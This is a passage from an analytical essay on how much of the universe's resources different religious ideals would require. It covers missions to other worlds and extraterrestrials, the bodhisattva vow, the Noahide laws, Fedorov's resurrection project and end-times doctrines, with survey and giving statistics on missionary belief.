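The verses on fighting are also open to dispute. Believers are to fight until there is no more *fitna* and religion is God's (8:39). If *fitna* means persecution, the fighting ends when Muslims can practise their faith in safety. If it means unbelief, the verse comes much closer to completeness. Classical law drew a different limit from 9:29, under which Muslims are to fight certain peoples of scripture until they pay a tax called the *jizya*. Those who paid kept their religion under Muslim rule. This is a claim to govern other people's worlds without converting their inhabitants, which none of the four formulas measures.

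### The vow to save all beings

In Mahayana Buddhism, a bodhisattva is someone who sets out to become a buddha for the sake of others. Many East Asian Buddhists recite four bodhisattva vows, the first of which is usually translated "Sentient beings are numberless; I vow to save them all." To save them means to free them from suffering and rebirth, and the vow covers animals, gods and the inhabitants of hells as well as humans.

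Taken literally, the bodhisattva's vow aims at completeness, the release of every being. The eighth-century Indian monk Shantideva prayed to remain for as long as space and living beings endure, to dispel the misery of the world. But if every being vowed to enter nirvana only after all the others, each would be waiting for the rest. Many Buddhists therefore read the vow as a promise to become a buddha as soon as possible and then help without limit, so each being released counts for something, as in conversion. Others see it mainly as training in compassion. The *Diamond Sutra* adds that although the bodhisattva leads countless beings to nirvana, in truth no being is led there, because anyone who still thinks in terms of separate beings is not a bodhisattva.

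On most Buddhist accounts, a baby continues an earlier stream of lives, so N doesn't rise when people have children or settle new planets. Each release from rebirth lowers the number of beings still in need. Resources could still matter, because Buddhists regard a human birth as a rare chance to hear and practise the teaching. A believer might conclude that a galaxy with room for many more human births would help, although one could equally doubt that comfortable settlers would look for a way out of existence.

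### Seven laws for everyone else

According to Forethought, "most religious views" would regard it as a moral catastrophe that most people follow the wrong faith or none. This fits missionary traditions better than it fits Judaism, which does not teach that everyone should become Jewish. Judaism does teach that the seven laws for the descendants of Noah apply to everyone. These laws forbid murder, theft, idolatry, blasphemy, sexual crimes and eating flesh taken from a living animal, and they require courts of justice.

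The philosopher and jurist Maimonides made that claim most strongly in the *Mishneh Torah*, the code of Jewish law he completed around 1180. He ruled that Jews must not force anyone to accept the Torah, but that Moses had commanded them to compel everyone in the world to accept the seven laws, on pain of death. Judaism, which Müller classed as non-missionary, thus contains, at least in theory, a duty to impose a minimum set of laws on everyone.

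Many later authorities say this duty applies only when Jews hold power over the people concerned, and others doubt that it binds Jews in general. The question had no practical importance for most of Jewish history. From the 1980s Menachem Mendel Schneerson, the leader of the Lubavitch Hasidim, revived the duty in a peaceful form, urging Jews to teach the seven laws to their neighbours.

Maimonides also cared about motive. A gentile who keeps the laws because God commanded them through Moses has a share in the world to come, but one who keeps them because of his own reasoning is not among "the pious of the nations". In the printed editions, such a person is not one of their wise men either, but in a manuscript reading that differs by a single letter, he is.

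If all 100 worlds banned murder and theft and had fair courts, they might satisfy the content of most of the seven laws while knowing nothing of Sinai. But Maimonides' standard for a share in the world to come also depends on motive, so the mission would still have to reach every one of them. Even so, the claim would take hardly any resources from anyone, since most of the laws are prohibitions.

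### Access to other people's worlds

Offering and conversion need people, and most people live on worlds that others control. A mission that owned all 900 empty places but could not enter the last ten inhabited worlds would never get past 0.90 on offering. If those ten worlds opened their ports, it could reach 1 without owning any of them.

The work itself would take modest resources even in a crowded cosmos. Suppose other people filled every available world and each received 100 hours of a preacher's undivided attention. A life of 80 years lasts about 700,000 hours. If an hour of a preacher's time takes the same resources as an hour of anyone else's, offering would use about one part in 7,000 of all resources. An hour every week for life, which might be closer to what conversion requires, would use about 0.6%. Both shares are far larger than those of the communal ideals but far smaller than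 that of increase, which could use all resources.

Resources can help missionaries gain some access to people. Mott valued mission hospitals partly because they let preachers reach communities that would otherwise have turned them away. The traveller Isabella Bird Bishop had told of Muslim tribes in Central Asia who, when asked whether they would receive a missionary, always said yes if he were a doctor. Mott thought schools had done the same among the higher castes of India. Great abundance would weaken this method, because people who already had all the medicine and teaching they could use would not need to let in a missionary to get them.

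Radio takes few resources and doesn't require permission to land, but a broadcast may fall short of Mott's standard because listeners can't ask questions and get prompt answers. The expansion of the universe also sets a deadline, because a mission can never reach a distant galaxy once that galaxy has moved out of range.

How many people a universal mission can reach depends largely on who has the right to refuse it. If each listener decides, missionaries can address everyone and accept that many will walk away, but if a community's leaders decide for all its members, one council can keep a whole world from hearing the message. Nozick's framework falls between these, since a community may exclude missionaries but must let its members leave. Curious members can then seek out the message elsewhere, though those who have never heard it have no particular reason to look for it.

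New people add to the demand. The gospel must reach people while they live, as Mott pointed out, so every generation has to do the work again. The world had about 1.6 billion people when he wrote and has more than eight billion now. Even if his volunteers had reached everyone alive then, practically nobody alive today would have heard the message as a result, except through the churches the volunteers left behind. Mott wanted those churches to be "self-propagating" for this reason. If they are, the converts do much of the work of reaching the next generation.

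A mission cannot control how many children outsiders have or how many worlds they settle. In the table, adding 100 unreached worlds halves both the offering and the conversion score, and adding even one undoes completeness. Believers with these ideals therefore have some reason to ask for a say in other people's expansion, or at least for a place on their ships. Believers who want increase object instead that outsiders are using room that worshippers could fill.

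### Would a mission extend to extraterrestrials?

N also depends on which beings can receive the message. The estimates of reachable stars assumed that nobody else lives there, so extraterrestrials may never affect N. But theologians have argued about them for centuries, and their arguments show which features of a being they think matter to a mission. Ethos Institute's *Astrotheology* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether Christ died only for our world or for many.

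Some conservative Protestants say that a mission to aliens would be pointless. Answers in Genesis' *Don’t Alienate the Aliens* argues that Adam's sin damaged the whole universe but that only Adam's descendants can be saved. It says baptising an alien would be "pointless at best, and a mockery at worst", and the organisation takes this as one reason to be confident that intelligent aliens do not exist. Its founder, Ken Ham, insisted that Jesus never became a "GodKlingon" or a "GodMartian". Why Evolution Is True's *Ken Ham calls U.S. space program a waste* (2014), a post on a critic's blog, quotes Ham and asks how sin could have reached beings who were not related to Adam.

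Ham's position excludes aliens but not human settlers. A colonist's great-grandchild in another galaxy would still be a descendant of Adam, so the mission could still grow with human settlement. Digital beings, which Forethought thinks may greatly outnumber biological ones, would presumably fall outside the mission.

According to Live Science's *Are Aliens Part of God's Plan, Too?*, Christian Weidemann, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, told a conference on interstellar travel in 2011 that if intelligent aliens exist, most of them are probably sinners, because humans should not assume that they themselves are unusual. But he did not think that Jesus had saved them. He also considered whether God might have become incarnate on each inhabited planet. He calculated that God would then have to be in about 250 places at once, a figure that rests on guesses about the number and lifespan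 of civilisations and allows 30 years for each incarnation. That works out at a new incarnation roughly every six weeks. Weidemann thought this impossible if God truly takes on a body.

Michael Waltemathe, a theologian at the same university, told the conference that the problem seemed to be unique to Christianity. Muslims could accept that God had sent other prophets to other planets, and those planets might then need no missionaries from Earth. Islam also has a precedent for listeners who are not human. In sura 72, a group of jinn overhears the Qur'an being recited and believes.

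In *Of Stars and Baptism*, the Vatican astronomer Guy Consolmagno (2013) describes the question of whether he would baptise an extraterrestrial as a trap. Saying yes seems presumptuous towards a race that may be older and wiser, and saying no reduces the faith to a local superstition. He answers "if they ask", because the Church baptises only on request. He and his fellow Jesuit Mueller also used the question as the title of a book, *Would You Baptize an Extraterrestrial?*, in which they ask what the message of Christ could mean in a universe that may contain countless other intelligent races.

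The reply covers baptism but not mission. Nobody can ask for baptism without having heard of it, so somebody must already have told the alien about Christ. A church that only answered requests would not demand access to anyone's world, but it would return to Mott's position if it first had to make sure everyone knew what to request.

Vatican Observatory's *Would you baptize an extraterrestrial?* cites Augustine in support of Consolmagno. Augustine discussed travellers' tales of people with dogs' heads or a single giant foot, and held that any "rational, mortal animal" is human, whatever its appearance. The post infers that he would have baptised a Klingon. But Augustine says in the same sentence that every such creature descends from the first man, which weakens the inference because a Klingon would not.

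*Extraterrestrial Soteriology* (2023) compares the debate on aliens with the ancient and medieval controversy over the antipodes, the supposed inhabitants of the far side of the Earth. Augustine doubted that they existed because he did not see how Adam's descendants could have crossed the ocean. When Europeans did find people across the Atlantic, Pope Paul III declared in 1537 that they were truly human and capable of receiving the faith, and the mission expanded to include them. That precedent suggests that a tradition's N can grow quickly on contact, but the people of the Americas were related to everyone else, and aliens presumably would not be.

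C. S. Lewis gave the most careful treatment in his essay "Religion and Rocketry", which appears in an edition of *The World's Last Night* from Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2021). He thought that aliens would pose a problem for Christianity only if we knew the answers to five questions:

1. Are there animals anywhere except on Earth?
2. Do any of them have rational souls, which for him included a sense of good beyond their own interest?
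3. Have any of these fallen, as humans have?
4. If so, has God denied them redemption through Christ's incarnation and death?
5. Is that the only kind of redemption possible?

For several of these questions, a "no" would leave missionaries with nothing to do. Creatures who had never fallen would not need saving, and God might have given others a remedy that humans wouldn't recognise. But Lewis allowed that redemption might start with humans and work outward through them, which would make a mission essential. The idea draws on Romans 8, where Paul writes that the whole creation is waiting for the children of God to come into their freedom, though Lewis thought Paul probably had only the Earth in mind.

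C. S. Lewis expected the first humans in space to be greedy adventurers or ruthless technicians, and he asked whether the missionaries who followed would recognise an unfallen race or denounce its harmless customs as sins. He thought Christians should prepare by resolving to resist "all theological imperialism". Christianity Today's *CS Lewis Warned Us About Close Encounters* (2023) also denies that Christians have a ready-made responsibility for "intergalactic evangelization". Lewis also wondered whether the distances between the stars were God's quarantine, which stopped a fallen species from infecting the others.

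## Whether God or believers must bring about the end

A Christian who reads in Colossians that God will reconcile all things in heaven and on earth may expect this to affect every galaxy. Her eschatology, meaning her religion's teaching about the end or final renewal of the world, covers the whole cosmos, but it doesn't require people to travel or settle there, because God does the work. Another Christian might share her hope but believe that God means to do the work through people, which would give him a reason to want spaceships.

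### Scope and labour

Let G be the resources people would need if they had to complete the promised end by themselves, and let h be the part of that work the teaching assigns to them, from 0 to 1. The demand on human resources is then

D = h · G

Suppose the promised end is the renewal of a million stars. If people must do everything, D is what it takes to renew all of them. If people must do a millionth of the work, D is what it takes to renew one. If God does everything, D is zero, even if the promise covers all 10¹⁸ stars within reach.

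Believers who only wait still have to eat, worship and bring up children in the faith, but these are the small needs of a communal ideal. The formula also leaves out anything that matter and energy cannot achieve, such as the forgiveness of sins. Because h measures how much matter and energy people must use, it would be practically zero if the end would come as soon as one generation repented, even though everything would then depend on people.

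### Before or after the thousand years

Chapter 20 of Revelation describes a thousand-year reign of Christ, the millennium. Premillennialists expect Christ to return before it, usually after conditions on Earth have become much worse, and to establish the reign himself. Postmillennialists expect him to return after it, and believe that preaching and reform, with God's help, will bring about this long age of peace and faith. Many other Christians, including most Catholic theologians, read the thousand years as a symbol of the present age of the Church.

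The American revivalist Charles Finney said in 1835 that if the Church did all its duty, the millennium might come to the United States in three years. That duty included fighting slavery and drunkenness. Dwight Moody, the best-known revivalist of the next generation and a premillennialist, compared the world to a wrecked ship and said God had given him a lifeboat and told him to save all he could. Both men expected Christ to rule over everything, but only Finney thought Christians could repair the world.

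Premillennialists have still founded many missions, some in the belief that Christ would return once every nation had heard the gospel. Their h is close to zero for mending the world, but they may also hold an ideal of offering. Most postmillennialists leave the last judgement and the new heavens and new earth to God, which limits the human task to converting the Earth and governing it well. That task would grow if people lived on other worlds, but no faster than the number of people to convert and govern.

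### An oath not to hurry

In the tractate Ketubot, the Babylonian Talmud derives three oaths from a line in the Song of Songs about not waking love before its time. Israel swore not to go up to its land "like a wall", which can mean all together or by force, and not to rebel against the nations. The nations swore not to oppress Israel too much. The same passage also mentions an oath not to force the end.

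Yoel Teitelbaum treats these oaths as binding in *Jewish Anti-Zionism as Political Theology*, a 2026 translation of his main political writings. He survived the Holocaust and built the Satmar Hasidim in New York into what is now the largest Hasidic dynasty. He held that any act meant to force the end breaks the oath, even if it fails, and he even explained the Holocaust as punishment for Zionist attempts to regain sovereignty early. After Israel captured the Old City of Jerusalem in 1967, he forbade his followers to visit the Western Wall.

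For Teitelbaum, then, h is zero and human work towards redemption does harm. Resources spent on hastening it would have negative value, so he would not accept them for that purpose even as a gift.

Torah Jews, a group that campaigns against Zionism, cites a stricter reading by the medieval commentator Rashi, on which the oath forbids even praying too much for the end. Another version of the Talmud's text has "delay" in place of "force", and Rashi takes it to mean that Jews must not delay redemption by sinning. On that version, people can help bring the end nearer by repenting, which does not involve taking land.

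Religious Zionists share the hope of a redeemed Israel and a world that acknowledges God, but they assign more of the work to people. Zvi Hirsch Kalischer, a rabbi in Prussia, argued in 1862 that redemption would begin with Jews settling and farming the land, and that miracles would follow. Abraham Isaac Kook, the first Ashkenazi chief rabbi of Palestine, thought that even secular pioneers were serving redemption without knowing it.

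They have several answers to the oaths. Some say the nations consented when the League of Nations endorsed a Jewish national home, so nobody went up by force. Others say the nations broke their own oath first, or that the oaths were never law. Hirhurim's *The Three Oaths, Part I* (2005), a post on a blog about Jewish law, points out that Maimonides called the oaths allegorical, and that some medieval authorities ruled out a mass return as impossible rather than forbidden. Maimonides called them allegorical in a letter warning the Jews of Yemen against following a man who claimed to be the messiah, and Teitelbaum relied on the same letter. The letter treats such movements as dangerous, but a warning about one claimant gives weaker support to a ban on every kind of settlement.

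The work religious Zionists take on involves little land. Israel and the West Bank together cover about 28,000 square kilometres, less than one part in 10,000 of the Earth's surface. But the work has to happen there, where other people live, some of whom also hold the land sacred. Land elsewhere can't replace it, just as it can't replace the Temple Mount.

### Waiting for the Mahdi

Many Muslims expect the Mahdi, "the guided one", who according to a well-known tradition will fill the earth with justice as it was once filled with oppression. Sunnis generally expect a man who has not yet appeared. Twelver Shia, who form the majority in Iran and Iraq, identify him with their twelfth imam, who they believe went into hiding in the ninth century and is still alive.

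Quietist Shia hold that only the hidden imam can set up a fully just government, so believers should wait patiently and keep the law. They cite a tradition that condemns every banner raised before he rises. Ruhollah Khomeini, who later led the Iranian revolution, replied in lectures to seminary students in 1970 that the imam might stay hidden for thousands more years, and that God could not have meant Islamic law to lapse for so long. He concluded that jurists should govern in the meantime.

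Khomeini argues that people have a large task during the wait, but he leaves the Mahdi's return and the end itself to God. Some Iranian politicians since the revolution, including the former president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, have gone further and spoken of preparing the ground for the Mahdi's return, which makes human labour part of bringing about the end.

How much believers must do can also change suddenly if someone claims to be the Mahdi. Muhammad Ahmad did so in Sudan in 1881, and his followers took Khartoum less than four years later. The militants who seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca in 1979 declared one of their own to be the Mahdi. For people who believed these claims, the waiting was over and obedience meant fighting. Their aim was still finite, since the tradition concerns justice on one planet.

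### Raising every ancestor

The Russian librarian Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) left almost all the work to people. He taught that humanity's "common task" was to abolish death and physically bring back everyone who had ever lived, through science. Dobieszewski notes that Fedorov distinguished *voskresenie*, resurrection, from *voskreshenie*, the raising of the dead by people, and made the second the centre of his philosophy. The 1990 English edition of Fedorov's *What was man created for?* quotes Tolstoy as writing that the plan was "not as crazy as it sounds", though he did not share it.

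In *Russian Thought Lecture 9 Nikolai Fedorov and the Utopia of the Resurrected*, Young (2013) describes how Fedorov thought resurrection might work. A dead body disintegrates and its particles scatter, so research teams would travel to the Moon, the planets and beyond to recover them. Resurrected ancestors would eventually live there, in bodies adapted to conditions that would kill people today. According to The Space Review, Fedorov thought the Earth was too small to hold every generation at once. In *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, Chepurin and Dubilet (2023) trace his interest in space to the famines of his time. He treated controlling the weather, controlling the Earth's movement and searching for "new lands" as parts of one question about how to protect people from hunger.

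In Fedorov's scheme, how much people do also affects how many are saved. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)* quotes him as saying that salvation may come without human participation, but that God would then save only the elect and the rest would suffer eternal punishment. This gives believers' work an urgency that it lacks in premillennialism.

The size of the task depends first on how many people have ever lived. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates about 117 billion births up to 2022 and projects 121 billion by 2050. It multiplies the estimated population in each period by an assumed birth rate, which is 80 per 1,000 people a year for all of prehistory. *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), a post on the personal blog Random Lives, objects that this rate implies a life expectancy of 10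 to 12 years, lower than in any documented population over a sustained period. Using a life expectancy of 24 years for farming peoples, it gets 66 billion births, although its figures for the time before farming are largely guesses. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gets about 93 billion or more than 140 billion from the same older data, depending on how it averages between dates. A round figure of 100 billion is good enough here.

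At 10 kilowatts each, 100 billion people would use 10¹⁵ watts, or about 3 parts in 10¹² of the Sun's output. But Fedorov was right about space, since half a hectare each would come to 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, about the whole surface of the Earth, oceans included. Ten planets like the Earth would house everyone at a density of ten billion people per planet. Even if every ancestor received a star, they would take only one in ten million of the reachable stars, by the lowest estimate.

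The number of people to resurrect would also stop growing, because Fedorov expected births to end once people had defeated death. Missionaries, by contrast, have new people to convert in every generation. Until death is defeated, each year of delay adds about 135 million births, on the Population Reference Bureau's projection, and any of those people who die before then will also need to be resurrected.

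Finding the particles could take far more resources than housing the people. A hundred billion bodies of 50 kilograms each would have less than a trillionth of the Earth's mass, but somebody would have to sift air, sea and soil to find their remains. Many atoms have belonged to more than one person, so Fedorov's plan to return particles to their original owners might be impossible to complete. If the search had to cover the rest of the universe, it could use any amount of resources.

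Fedorov also wanted people to "assume control over everything that nature now controls", including the courses of the stars and planets, because he thought the universe had no meaning or order until people reshaped it. This aim extends to the whole reachable universe. A follower of Fedorov therefore holds a mixed ideal. The satiable part is fulfilled once every ancestor is alive and housed, but the rest continues as long as any matter remains uncontrolled. How the follower weighs these parts matters more than whether 66 billion or 140 billion people have lived.

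### Baptism for the dead

Members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints are immersed in water on behalf of named dead people, whose spirits, they believe, can then accept or refuse the baptism. Joseph Smith, the Church's founder, began to teach the practice in 1840 and later wrote that "neither can we without our dead be made perfect". Fedorov similarly thought the living could not have immortality unless they raised the dead.

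Latter-day Saints do not baptise children who died before age eight, because they believe such children are already saved. Random Lives suggests that for most of history perhaps half of all children died before age five, so about 50 billion of the 100 billion would need baptism. If each baptism took an hour of work, including the paperwork, a million volunteers who each gave 1,000 hours a year could finish in about 50 years. Baptising the roughly 60 million people who die each year would add about three years. The Church also performs other rites for the dead, some of which take longer. If all the rites together took ten hours per person, ten million volunteers could finish in the same time.

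Using 10 kilowatts for 50 billion hours would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in about five billionths of a second. The demand is finite for any finite number of people. Even if people filled every world within reach, an hour for each 80-year life would use only about one part in 700,000 of all resources.

Most of the dead left no written record, so Latter-day Saints cannot find all the names they need for temple work. Their leaders have taught that God will reveal the missing names during the millennium, when temple work will continue. People would still perform the rite, but God would supply the names they could not find. Fedorov, by contrast, expected people to recover every ancestor themselves.

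Some outsiders object to the practice. After protests from Jewish groups, the Church agreed in 1995 to stop baptising Holocaust victims unless they were ancestors of its members, but some members later continued to baptise them. Like the Navajo Nation's objection to remains on the Moon, this objection is an external preference that more resources cannot satisfy.

Latter-day Saint teaching also includes a much larger hope. Smith's revelations promise that faithful couples will have offspring forever in the life to come and describe God as the maker of worlds without number. If this increase comes after the resurrection through powers that God grants, believers don't need to claim any stars for it today. But some believers assign more of the work to people. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, which thinks science can help bring about the resurrection, includes passages from Fedorov in its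 collection *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*.

### What believers expect and what they do about it

In April 2022 Pew Research Center surveyed 10,156 US adults from an online panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Asked whether "we are living in the end times", 39% said yes and 58% said no. Among those in historically Black Protestant churches, 76% said yes, compared with 63% of evangelicals and 27% of Catholics.

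Pew also asked whether Jesus will return to Earth someday, and 55% said he will. It then offered these people different views of what will happen first:

| What comes before Jesus returns | US adults | Evangelicals |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions worsen to a low point for humanity | 20% | 44% |
| Conditions improve to a high point of peace and prosperity | 3% | not given |
| It is impossible to know | about a third | 45% |

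The first answer fits premillennialism and the second fits postmillennialism, so on this measure Americans who expect decline outnumber those who expect progress by almost seven to one. However, the answers cover only the order of events, not who has to bring them about. Someone could expect the world to get worse and still think that missionaries must finish their work first. Most people who expect the return do not expect it soon. Only 10% of adults thought it would definitely or probably happen in their lifetime.

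Belief in an approaching end could make people less willing to invest in the future. According to The Baptist Paper's *Study shows 2 in 5 Americans agree* (2022), 14% of Americans believe both that these are the end times and that the world will get worse until Jesus returns. Pew figures reported by Beliefnet apparently show that 51% of people who think these are the end times call climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 62% of people who don't think these are the end times. Beliefnet describes the 51% as the share of worried people who expect the end, but this is probably a mistake, because it would mean that nearly everyone who expects the end is worried about climate change.

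The 11-point gap is modest, and politics may explain part of it, since Pew found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe in the end times. But the political scientists David Barker and David Bearce found in 2013 that believers in the Second Coming were less supportive of action on climate change, even after they adjusted for party and ideology. Neither result shows that believers stop planning for the future altogether.

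Muslims in some countries are more likely to expect the Mahdi soon. For *The World's Muslims: Unity and Diversity* (2012), Pew asked Muslims in 23 countries whether he would return in their lifetime. In Afghanistan 83% said he would, as did 72% in Iraq and 68% in Turkey. This question doesn't distinguish quietists from activists either, because both can expect him soon.

### Does doctrine follow opportunity?

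A sceptic might say that groups leave the end to God only while they are too weak to bring it about themselves, and that they will decide they have a duty to act once they can. If so, h would be near zero for many traditions today only because none of them can reach the stars.

Religious Zionism fits this suspicion fairly well. Kalischer wrote when a few Jewish families had recently become rich and influential, and as early as 1836 he had asked a Rothschild to buy the land of Israel. The settlement movement Gush Emunim, whose leaders saw settling the West Bank as a step in redemption, began in 1974, seven years after Israel captured the territory. Shaul Magid, Teitelbaum's translator, writes that even some of Teitelbaum's ultra-Orthodox community softened towards Zionism once they could pray at the holy sites. But Teitelbaum became more hostile to it, and Satmar continued to grow.

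American Protestants moved the other way. Postmillennialism was common before the Civil War, when the United States was a minor power, and declined as the country became the richest in the world. The Civil War and the First World War seem to have discouraged people more than the country's new wealth and power encouraged them. Premillennialists later became politically active without changing their doctrine. Jerry Falwell preached in 1965 that ministers should win souls and stay out of politics. In 1979 he founded the Moral Majority to organise conservative Christians, though he still expected the world to get worse until Christ returned.

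In Shia Islam, Khomeini set out his doctrine of clerical rule nine years before he took power. After 2003, Ali al-Sistani, the most influential cleric in Iraq, could have demanded clerical rule but did not. Muhammad Ahmad had few resources when he declared himself the Mahdi, and the declaration brought him an army.

Fedorov devised his plan decades before anyone could reach orbit. Some writers credit him with inspiring the Soviet space programme, but Siddiqi (2016), in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, thinks they exaggerate his influence and understate that of Bolshevik enthusiasm for science and technology. When Russians reached space, the Orthodox Church did not adopt Fedorov's common task.

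These few well-known cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that new means mostly help one existing reading gain followers over another. Since most large traditions already contain an activist reading, a group that now waits for God to act might later act itself. If there were a 1% chance that its heirs would come to see renewing every star as their own task, its expected demand would be 1% of all cosmic resources, far more than its communal life could ever use.

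## How common each ideal is among believers today

No poll has asked believers how much of the universe they would want, so the evidence about which ideal they hold is indirect. It comes from the religions they belong to, what they tell interviewers, where they send their money and how they spend their time. Membership and professed belief suggest that universal missions are the more common ideal, but believers' use of money and time suggests that nearly everyone puts their own community first.

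### Membership

A simple first measure is the share of people who belong to the religions Müller listed as missionary (Buddhism, Christianity and Islam). Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) drew on more than 2,700 censuses, surveys and population registers from 201 countries and territories. It estimated that in 2020 Christians were 28.8% of the world's population, Muslims 25.6% and Buddhists 4.1%, or 58.5% together. Hindus and Jews together made up 15.1%.

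Among people with a religion, 77% belonged to one of the three missionary religions. These religions' combined share of the world's population fell by 0.8 percentage points over the decade. The Christian share fell by 1.8 points and the Muslim share rose by 1.8, so the net fall came entirely from Buddhists.

Pew sorts people by what they call themselves, which misses some traditions without formal membership. A Chinese family can burn incense for its ancestors every spring and still tell a census taker that it has no religion. Zurlo, Johnson and Crossing's *Status of Global Christianity, 2023, in the Context of 1900–2050* (2023) counts such people separately, with 459 million followers of Chinese folk religion and 289 million "ethnoreligionists", who follow the religion of a single people.

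| Share of world population | Pew, 2020 | Zurlo and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Christians, Muslims and Buddhists | 58.5% | 64.0% |
| Hindus and Jews | 15.1% | 13.7% |
| Chinese folk religion and ethnoreligions | under other headings | 9.3% |
| All other religions | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| No religion | 24.2% | 11.2% |

On Pew's figures, the traditions that Müller would have called non-missionary are about a quarter the size of the missionary ones. Adding folk religion and ethnoreligions raises the ratio to more than a third. The missionary religions are also larger in the second column, partly because Zurlo and colleagues include secret believers among Christians. These estimates can change substantially. In October 2026, after new censuses and a reassessment of China, the World Christian Database, which supplies the figures for such tables, cut its estimate of the Christian share in 2025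 from 32.2% to 30.9%, a reduction of about 100 million people.

Both counts put the missionary religions far ahead, but they treat everyone in a tradition as holding the same ideal. Barna, an American firm that surveys Christians, reported in 2018 that 51% of US churchgoers did not know the term "Great Commission", the usual name for Jesus' command to make disciples of all nations. Some of them may know the verse without the name, but a membership count treats all of them as holding the missionary ideal either way.

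### Belief

Surveys that ask about conversion measure the missionary ideal more directly. Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims* asked Muslims whether Islam is the one true faith leading to eternal life in heaven, and whether they have a religious duty to try to convert others. An earlier report on the same project, Pew Research Center (2012), describes more than 38,000 face-to-face interviews in over 80 languages. Pew did the African interviews in 2008 and 2009 and the rest in 2011 and 2012, so the answers are well over a decade old.

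In 34 of 38 countries, at least half of Muslims said that only Islam leads to heaven. In most countries at least half also accepted a duty to convert others, but the figures varied widely:

| Country | Muslims who say they have a duty to convert others |
|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 96% |
| Jordan | 92% |
| Egypt | 88% |
| Pakistan | 85% |
| Malaysia | 79% |
| Bangladesh | 69% |
| Lebanon | 52% |
| Azerbaijan | 42% |
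| Indonesia | 31% |

At least three-quarters of Muslims in every sub-Saharan country surveyed accepted the duty, but 77% in Kazakhstan and 72% in Albania rejected it.

Counting countries is slightly misleading, because Indonesia has more Muslims than almost any other country and 65% of them said they had no such duty. If we weight Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh by their Muslim populations, about 60% of the roughly 600 million Muslims there accept the duty. This is a smaller majority than the African and Middle Eastern figures suggest.

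People who pray more are more likely to accept the missionary duty. In Lebanon, 63% of Muslims who prayed several times a day accepted it, compared with 33% of those who prayed less often. In Russia the gap was 27 percentage points. If the most observant believers also have the most say over how a community uses its resources, a simple average understates the missionary tendency.

Pew Research Center found that many of the same Muslims want their country to adopt sharia, traditional Islamic law, but that many of sharia's supporters would apply it only to Muslims. A person can therefore believe that everyone should become a Muslim without thinking that non-Muslims must live under Islamic law.

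The word "convert" covers several different aims, which the historian Martin Goodman separated in *Mission and Conversion* (1994), a study of religion in the Roman Empire. Informing missionaries have something to tell others but care little how their hearers respond. Educating missionaries want their hearers to live better but do not need them to join, while proselytizing missionaries want them to join. Apologetic missionaries ask outsiders to respect a god without worshipping it. Goodman used these distinctions to argue that first-century Jews did little to recruit gentiles, although many scholars had credited them with a large mission to do so, and that the early Christians' wish to enrol everybody was unusual in the ancient world.

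A Muslim who told Pew's interviewers about a duty to convert others may have had *da'wa* in mind, the Arabic word for inviting people to Islam. *Da'wa* can mean informing or educating people, which resembles the ideal of offering, as well as recruiting them, which is closer to the ideal of conversion.

Many young American Christians seem to draw Goodman's distinction between informing people about a faith, which they consider a duty, and trying to recruit them, which they consider wrong. Barna surveyed about a thousand practising Christians in 2018 for *Reviving Evangelism*. Among millennials, 96% agreed that being a witness about Jesus was part of their faith. But 47% also agreed at least somewhat that it is wrong to share one's beliefs with someone of another faith in the hope that they will one day adopt them, compared with 19% of baby boomers.

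In a separate Barna study of Christians who had talked about their faith with others, the proportion who thought every Christian has a responsibility to share their faith fell from 89% in 1993 to 64% in 2017. The fall among all Christians might be larger or smaller.

Pew interviewed 29,999 adults in India in 2019 and 2020 for *Religion in India*. About 80% said that respecting other religions was a very important part of belonging to their own. Yet 67% of Hindus thought it very important to stop Hindu women from marrying outside the religion, and 80% of Muslims said the same of Muslim women. Many respondents were tolerant and also wanted a firm boundary between communities. This combination roughly matches a communal ideal, although it includes an external preference about whom other members marry.

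Saying yes to an interviewer takes no effort, and none of these surveys asked what people would give up for a mission.

### Money

Christians are the only large group for whom anyone publishes worldwide estimates of mission spending. Zurlo and colleagues put the personal income of all Christians in 2023 at $56,000 billion. Of this, Christians gave $945 billion to Christian causes, and foreign missions received $55 billion. Their figures for earlier years give these shares:

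| | 1900 | 1970 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving as a share of Christians' income | 3.0% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Foreign missions as a share of giving | 2.5% | 4.3% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Foreign missions as a share of income | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

In 2023, foreign missions received about $1 of every $1,000 that Christians earned. *Status of Global Christianity 2025* (2025) no longer lists mission income, so 2023 is the latest year available.

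These figures are rough. According to the World Christian Database, the income figure is calculated as if every Christian earned the national average, so it would be wrong wherever Christians are richer or poorer than average. The Christian Century complained that even the rounded statistics in an earlier set of tables sounded precise, citing an estimate of 1,999,566,000 nominal Christians in mid-2000. The magazine considered the figure for "ecclesiastical crime" the least certain. In *Tracking $62 Billion in Ecclesiastical Crime*, Johnson applied general findings on fraud to church giving and concluded that Christians probably lose $7 billion more to embezzlement each year than foreign missions receive.

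Foreign missions are also only part of the effort to convert people. A congregation that runs a course for curious neighbours, for example, pays for it out of its ordinary budget. The share of income spent on missions of every kind must therefore be higher than 0.1%, though nobody seems to know by how much.

American records are better, and they show a decline in the share of church giving that supports work overseas. *Do Church Leaders Know How Important They Are* (empty tomb, inc., 2025) reports that about two cents of each dollar given to US churches in 2022 supported their denominations' overseas work. Among 11 denominations between 1916 and 1927, the average was eight cents. Members also gave less of their income to churches, down from 3.02% in 1968 to 2.05% in 2018, according to *Long-Term Declines in Church Giving and Membership Can Be Addressed* (empty tomb, inc., 2021). Together,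 the recent figures suggest that about 0.04% of members' income goes to overseas work.

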